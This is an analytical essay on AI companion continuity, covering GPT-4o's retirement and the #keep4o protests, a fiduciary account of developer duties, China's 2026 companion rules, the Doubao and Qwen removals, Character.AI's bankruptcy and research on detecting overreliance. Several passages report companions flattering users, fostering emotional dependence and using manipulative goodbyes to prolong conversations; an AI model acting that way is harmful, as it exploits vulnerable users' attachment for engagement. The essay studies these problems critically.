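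The option to go back helped, but people still expected to mourn far more than if the company had left the companion alone. This fits Lange's claim that undoing an update does not repair the relationship. But participants may simply have disliked imagining a cold companion. The results for improvements suggest that a company cannot judge an update by technical quality alone, since participants agreed that the companion with 600 other loves was more capable.

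### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the old model. Within days, after protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

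Getting the model back did not give users control of it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Such a switch is a clear failure of non-substitutability. OpenAI then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving notice on 29 January.

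In one of two studies of the protests, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in August 2025. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to the model and 13% showed practical dependence on it. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Language about rights appeared in 52% of posts that described the change in coercive words such as "forced", compared with 15% of posts with few or no coercive words. Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Only 31 posts were in the coercive-wording group, but the result suggests that some users objected to the exercise of power itself as well as to the loss.

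Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the disputed one, to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship and 29% cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision.

These figures are shares of posts, not users. People who post under a protest hashtag have already decided to protest, and some post many times. They may also exaggerate their grief for an audience, as Lai points out. The posts cannot show how many users were attached to GPT-4o, or how many were indifferent or glad to see it go. According to OpenAI's notice, 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but that figure does not measure how much they relied on it.

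*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a later paper in which De Freitas and his team compared 54,861 posts about Replika and ChatGPT from before and after updates. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. This is only partial evidence of the updates' effect, because different people may have been posting before and after. The researchers measured what people wrote and did not assess anyone's mental health.

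### Whether newer models lost their empathy

OpenAI said it had built some of GPT-4o's warmth into later models, but four people with AI companions told Semafor that those models did not communicate in the same way (*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*).

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, and the researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. An AI judge scored the 2,100 replies. Average empathy scores were 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10 and did not differ statistically significantly. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). When the scripted user was a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for noticing the crisis fell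 to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The study does not show that users imagined the change. It did not include GPT-5.2, the model to which OpenAI said most usage had moved by January. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and no human experts checked its scores. The scripts lasted only ten turns, so they could not capture what someone loses if a new model is equally empathetic but lacks the manner they got used to over a year of conversations.

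The crisis scores complicate the case against the developer's power, because a company that can take away a beloved companion can also replace a model that misses signs of self-harm. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a #keep4o campaigner proposed in October that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so that OpenAI would not have to keep running it. People with suitable hardware could then run their companions outside OpenAI's control, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model's mistakes for them.

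## What developers owe to users who have become attached

Developers need some freedom to revise their assistants so that they can replace a dangerous model. Lange would let them keep that freedom but proposes three limits on how they use it. These limits would partly make up for users' inability to hold developers accountable within the relationship.

He calls one of them commitment calibration. If a companion tells its user "I'll always be here for you", the company should be willing to keep that promise, or else design the companion not to make it. He would also separate decisions about updates from the company's commercial interests, much as financial regulation stops advisers from acting on conflicts of interest. Independent reviewers would examine updates that affect existing relationships, and companies would face limits on making money from intimate disclosures. Finally, a company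 that implies a companion will last should provide "continuity assurance", which includes advance notice of personality changes, a period for opting out, a chat history that users can take elsewhere, and help if the service closes.

Calibrating users' expectations could do the most good, because it applies before anyone is attached. It is also hard to check, because a companion can raise expectations without promising anything. For example, one that remembers a user's birthday every year implies that it will be there for the next one.

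### How a developer could become a fiduciary

Lange's later paper, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, published in August 2026, treats the developer as a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, exercises discretion over the interests of a person who relies on them. On Lange's account, the duty depends on an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Discretion alone isn't enough, since employers have a great deal of it over their employees without owing them this kind of duty.

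Developers rarely give such an undertaking in words, but Lange thinks they give it through design, by building an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user. The undertaking is stronger if the assistant's purpose is companionship or sensitive advice, if it invites people to disclose a lot, and if the company expects them to keep using it for a long time. Once the undertaking passes a threshold, all the duties apply, though they are more demanding for a companion than for a productivity tool. A general assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal details, would already be past that threshold.

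This step is open to doubt. A good waiter also seems attentive and concerned, and nobody thinks he has undertaken to put the diner's interests ahead of the restaurant's. Lange could reply that the waiter doesn't spend months collecting the diner's secrets, but that difference shows how much the user relies on the developer, not that the developer agreed to anything. Some legal scholars think fiduciary duties are only the contract terms the parties would have chosen if they had discussed the matter. If they are right, a clear enough contract could presumably remove the duties. Lange does not try to settle this.

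If developers are fiduciaries, they owe users four duties:

| Duty | What it asks of the developer | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its interest in engagement above users' interests | Separate the teams that answer for engagement figures from those that decide how the assistant behaves |
| Care | To find out about harms that build up slowly, and act on them | Monitor patterns across many users, with outside reviewers |
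| Candour | Not to convey commitments it won't keep, and to disclose important changes | Give notice and reasons before changing an assistant's personality or memory |
| Good faith | To revise the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship users entered | Record the grounds for each major revision |

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from is disloyal even if the investment does well, because she had a conflict of interest when she made the decision. Lange sees the same conflict wherever a company's interest in retention or revenue shapes how it trains an assistant. The company must remove the conflict if it can, or keep it from affecting decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Separate teams would help contain the conflict, but Lange doubts that current methods can fully disentangle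 engagement from what companies train their models to do.

In 2016, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that digital services in general should count as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in 2019. According to Lange, they objected that platforms have a conflict of interest built into their business, that the duties would be hard to enforce at that scale, and that the fiduciary label could crowd out stronger measures. Lange replies that his proposal is narrower. It covers only extended use of assistants that meet his conditions, it concerns how companies organise themselves, and he offers it as an addition to regulation and competition policy.

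The narrower scope does little about the conflict of interest, which may be at its worst in companion apps. Lange answers the problem better by demanding that a company stop if it can't contain the conflict. That demand would threaten the business model of much of the industry. If nobody enforces it, a company could set up a review board and carry on much as before, and Khan and Pozen's worry about the label looks justified. Lange acknowledges this risk.

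### Changing an assistant for the user's own good

Lange disagrees with earlier work mainly about changes that developers make to help users. Manzini and colleagues, who draw on the ethics of care, want developers to learn what users need and respond to it, which seems to let a developer change an assistant because users would be better off. The duty of good faith forbids such a change unless users authorise it or law or safety requires it.

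Suppose a developer decides that an assistant that pushes back on requests more often would serve users better. It forecasts that engagement will fall, but it announces the change in advance, explains why and goes ahead. The update overrides instructions that some users had written for how the assistant should work with them. The developer has met its duties of loyalty, care and candour, because it isn't chasing profit, has ignored no known harm and has hidden nothing. Lange thinks it has still wronged these users, even if it is right about what is good for them, because they never agreed to its view of their good. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently but lets her own ideology guide her choices.

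Developers could still build a new assistant this way, because its users would sign up for it as designed. They could also change an existing one to obey the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and third parties, as long as that is their real reason.

Lange's position seems right for most users, and a setting that preserved the old behaviour would often resolve the disagreement. The position is less convincing for users who are emotionally dependent. Someone who can't face losing a flattering assistant is poorly placed to decide whether it should flatter less, and a care ethicist could say that this is when the developer should step in. The duty of care Lange describes also requires developers to act on patterns of harm that users can't see. Both sides would therefore let a developer act on some evidence of harm, but they disagree in practice about how strong the evidence must be and who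 should judge it. Lange suggests independent review rather than leaving the final decision to the developer.

### China's rules on human-like AI services

China regulates dependence on AI companions. Five government bodies issued rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a full Japanese translation. The rules apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

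Providers must not pander to users so much that users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. They may not aim to replace social contact, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time. If a user seems too dependent, they must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation. This rule appears to outlaw the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

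The rules do not ban companions for adults, and they encourage providers to develop companionship for elderly people. A provider that ends a service must tell users in advance, or publish a prompt announcement if it can't, but the rules set no minimum notice period. Users can copy and delete their chat histories, but have no right to move a working companion to another company. A provider making a major technical change must prepare a safety assessment for the regulator, but has no specific duty to warn users that an update will change a companion's personality. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), and the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

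### The removals of July 2026

Tencent withdrew custom agents from its Yuanbao app in June, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). On 4 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would remove theirs from Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day China's new rules took effect. These agents included romantic partners, game characters and imitations of dead relatives.

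羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) describes the shutdown notices from Doubao and Qwen. Doubao gave "product function adjustment" as its reason. It let users read old conversations until 15 October and suggested saving them as screenshots or text exports. It also pointed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, where they could create new characters. Qwen users would lose access to their histories on 15 July. A separate Qwen message cited "upgrade and maintenance" and gave 10 July as the shutdown date for human-like and user-made agents, which left users only six days.

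Doubao had no bulk export, so users had to select messages one by one. 姜 describes a woman who learned that her companion was gone only when she tried to open it, three days after the shutdown, to talk about a relative's death. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reports that users who rebuilt characters on Maoxiang or elsewhere found that the voice, way of talking and memory had changed.

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) also describes people who uninstalled the apps in protest and a campaign that urged users to phone the authorities and the companies. By mid-August, consumer complaint sites had received nearly a thousand complaints, and the companies had not responded publicly. Some users on the social network Weibo,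 however, saw the removals as a way to run the business better and comply with the rules, according to Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026).

The companies did poorly by the standard of candour. They gave notice, but their stated reasons did not mention the new rules, and Qwen users had at most eleven days to save what might be years of conversation. The companies don't seem to have met the duty of care either. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) quotes a student who said she had talked to her Doubao companion for more than five hours a day. Doubao's developer could presumably see such patterns, yet the reported notices offered heavy users no support or gradual ending.

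Whether the companies met their duties of loyalty and good faith depends on their motives, which outsiders can't easily establish. The duty of good faith allows changes that the law requires, but this law left adult companions legal, and ByteDance kept offering them on Maoxiang. An observer whom Ma and Zhang interviewed suggested that the companies also wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects. If that was the main reason, Lange's exception doesn't cover the change. ByteDance also sent users to another of its own companion apps, which did little to protect them from dependence.

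The removals probably did the most harm to the people regulators most wanted to protect. A woman named Chen told Sixth Tone that she had modelled a Doubao agent on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. The chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, which is the kind of harm the rules address. When the agent disappeared, she was overcome with grief, joined a rights-protection group and paid to recreate it on another platform. A rule against inducing dependence does not help someone who is already dependent, and the simplest way for a company to comply may be to cut that person off. Doctors often take patients off sedatives gradually because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Regulators could similarly require companies to phase companions out gradually.

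Some users may still be better off in the long run. In the trial mentioned earlier, regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI became less lonely, though they had not lost a partner against their will. Chen Yu, who studies AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn, save memories and move characters elsewhere. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and calls for regulators to consider users' mental state as well. This would help users like Chen, because the rules give special protections only to minors and the elderly.

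### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial characters, filed for bankruptcy protection in the US on 12 October 2026. According to 爱范儿, it had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A company in that position can't reliably promise users that its service will continue, however sincere the promise.

*What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?* (EshAlora, 2026) pieces together what the case meant for users. The company told the court that it did not believe its roughly 163 million past and present users were creditors, and that emailing them all would cost too much. It would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. A Disney subsidiary bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, but not for the app or the chats. Users could request their data, but an export could take three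 to four weeks.

In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to impose conditions on any buyer, including a right for users to delete their data before the sale. The company's attorney told the court on 15 October that nobody had yet bid to buy the user data or run the chatbot. When the broadcaster KQED asked whether the chats were for sale, the company did not say.

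Users could therefore keep their companions only if the company found a buyer who wanted to run the platform, regardless of what the companions had told them. Such a sale also puts continuity in conflict with privacy, because a companion can't remember its user without some record of their conversations. A buyer who kept the companions running would need the same intimate material that the attorneys general wanted users to be able to delete. Lange asks for both continuity and limits on making money from disclosures, but does not explain which should take priority when they conflict. The company could ask each user whether to transfer or delete the chats. Even if it couldn't afford to email everyone, a message in the app would reach those who still use it.

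The fiduciary account offers users little protection if a developer goes bankrupt. A bankrupt trustee's own creditors generally can't take property she holds in trust, and Lange writes that a developer's control over an assistant is "held in trust". But he proposes internal procedures, not a legal claim that users could bring to a bankruptcy court. To protect users in a bankruptcy, the law would have to recognise such a claim or require companies to set money aside for an orderly closure.

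### Other laws and company policies

Outside China, some rules and company policies address dependence but do little about continuity. California's SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, but it does not require notice before a companion is discontinued. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, has discouraged replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, a similar document for its Claude models, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user would be. Neither document, in those versions, gives users a right to keep a particular model.

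### Detecting overreliance

China's rules and Lange's duty of care both require companies to notice when users become too dependent. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can do this. They defined 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether one's feelings are justified. Human annotators looked for these behaviours in 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika.

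The annotators found at least one of the behaviours in 63% of the conversations, but harm linked to the AI in only 10.5%. The behaviour they recorded most often was sharing one's private life, which is much of what people use a companion for, so the 63% figure does not mean that most of these users were dependent.

The researchers then gave the task to three open models, with various prompts. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompt met their standard for satisfactory detection. No combination detected any instance of the other two, which were users saying that they had no need to talk to other people (five instances) and users returning compulsively (one instance). These may be among the clearest signs of dependence, but with so few examples, we can't tell much from this test about whether a model could learn to recognise them.

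A larger share of the successful detectors' alarms would also be false in everyday use, because the behaviour is rarer there. In the test, one message in five showed the behaviour. In the full set of conversations, only 16 of 12,726 messages contained a user's claim that the AI alone could meet their needs. If a detector caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 2% of other messages, about 92% of its alarms in the test would be correct. In the full set, it would catch about 14 real cases and raise about 254 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

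A company could reduce false alarms by waiting for several signs to recur together, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. It could also use information from outside the text, such as how often someone logs in. But closer monitoring means looking further into people's intimate lives, and Lange concedes that the duty to know about harm also gives the developer power over the user. He would accept a system that hides some harms from the developer to protect privacy, but not one that the developer chose to avoid finding out about them.
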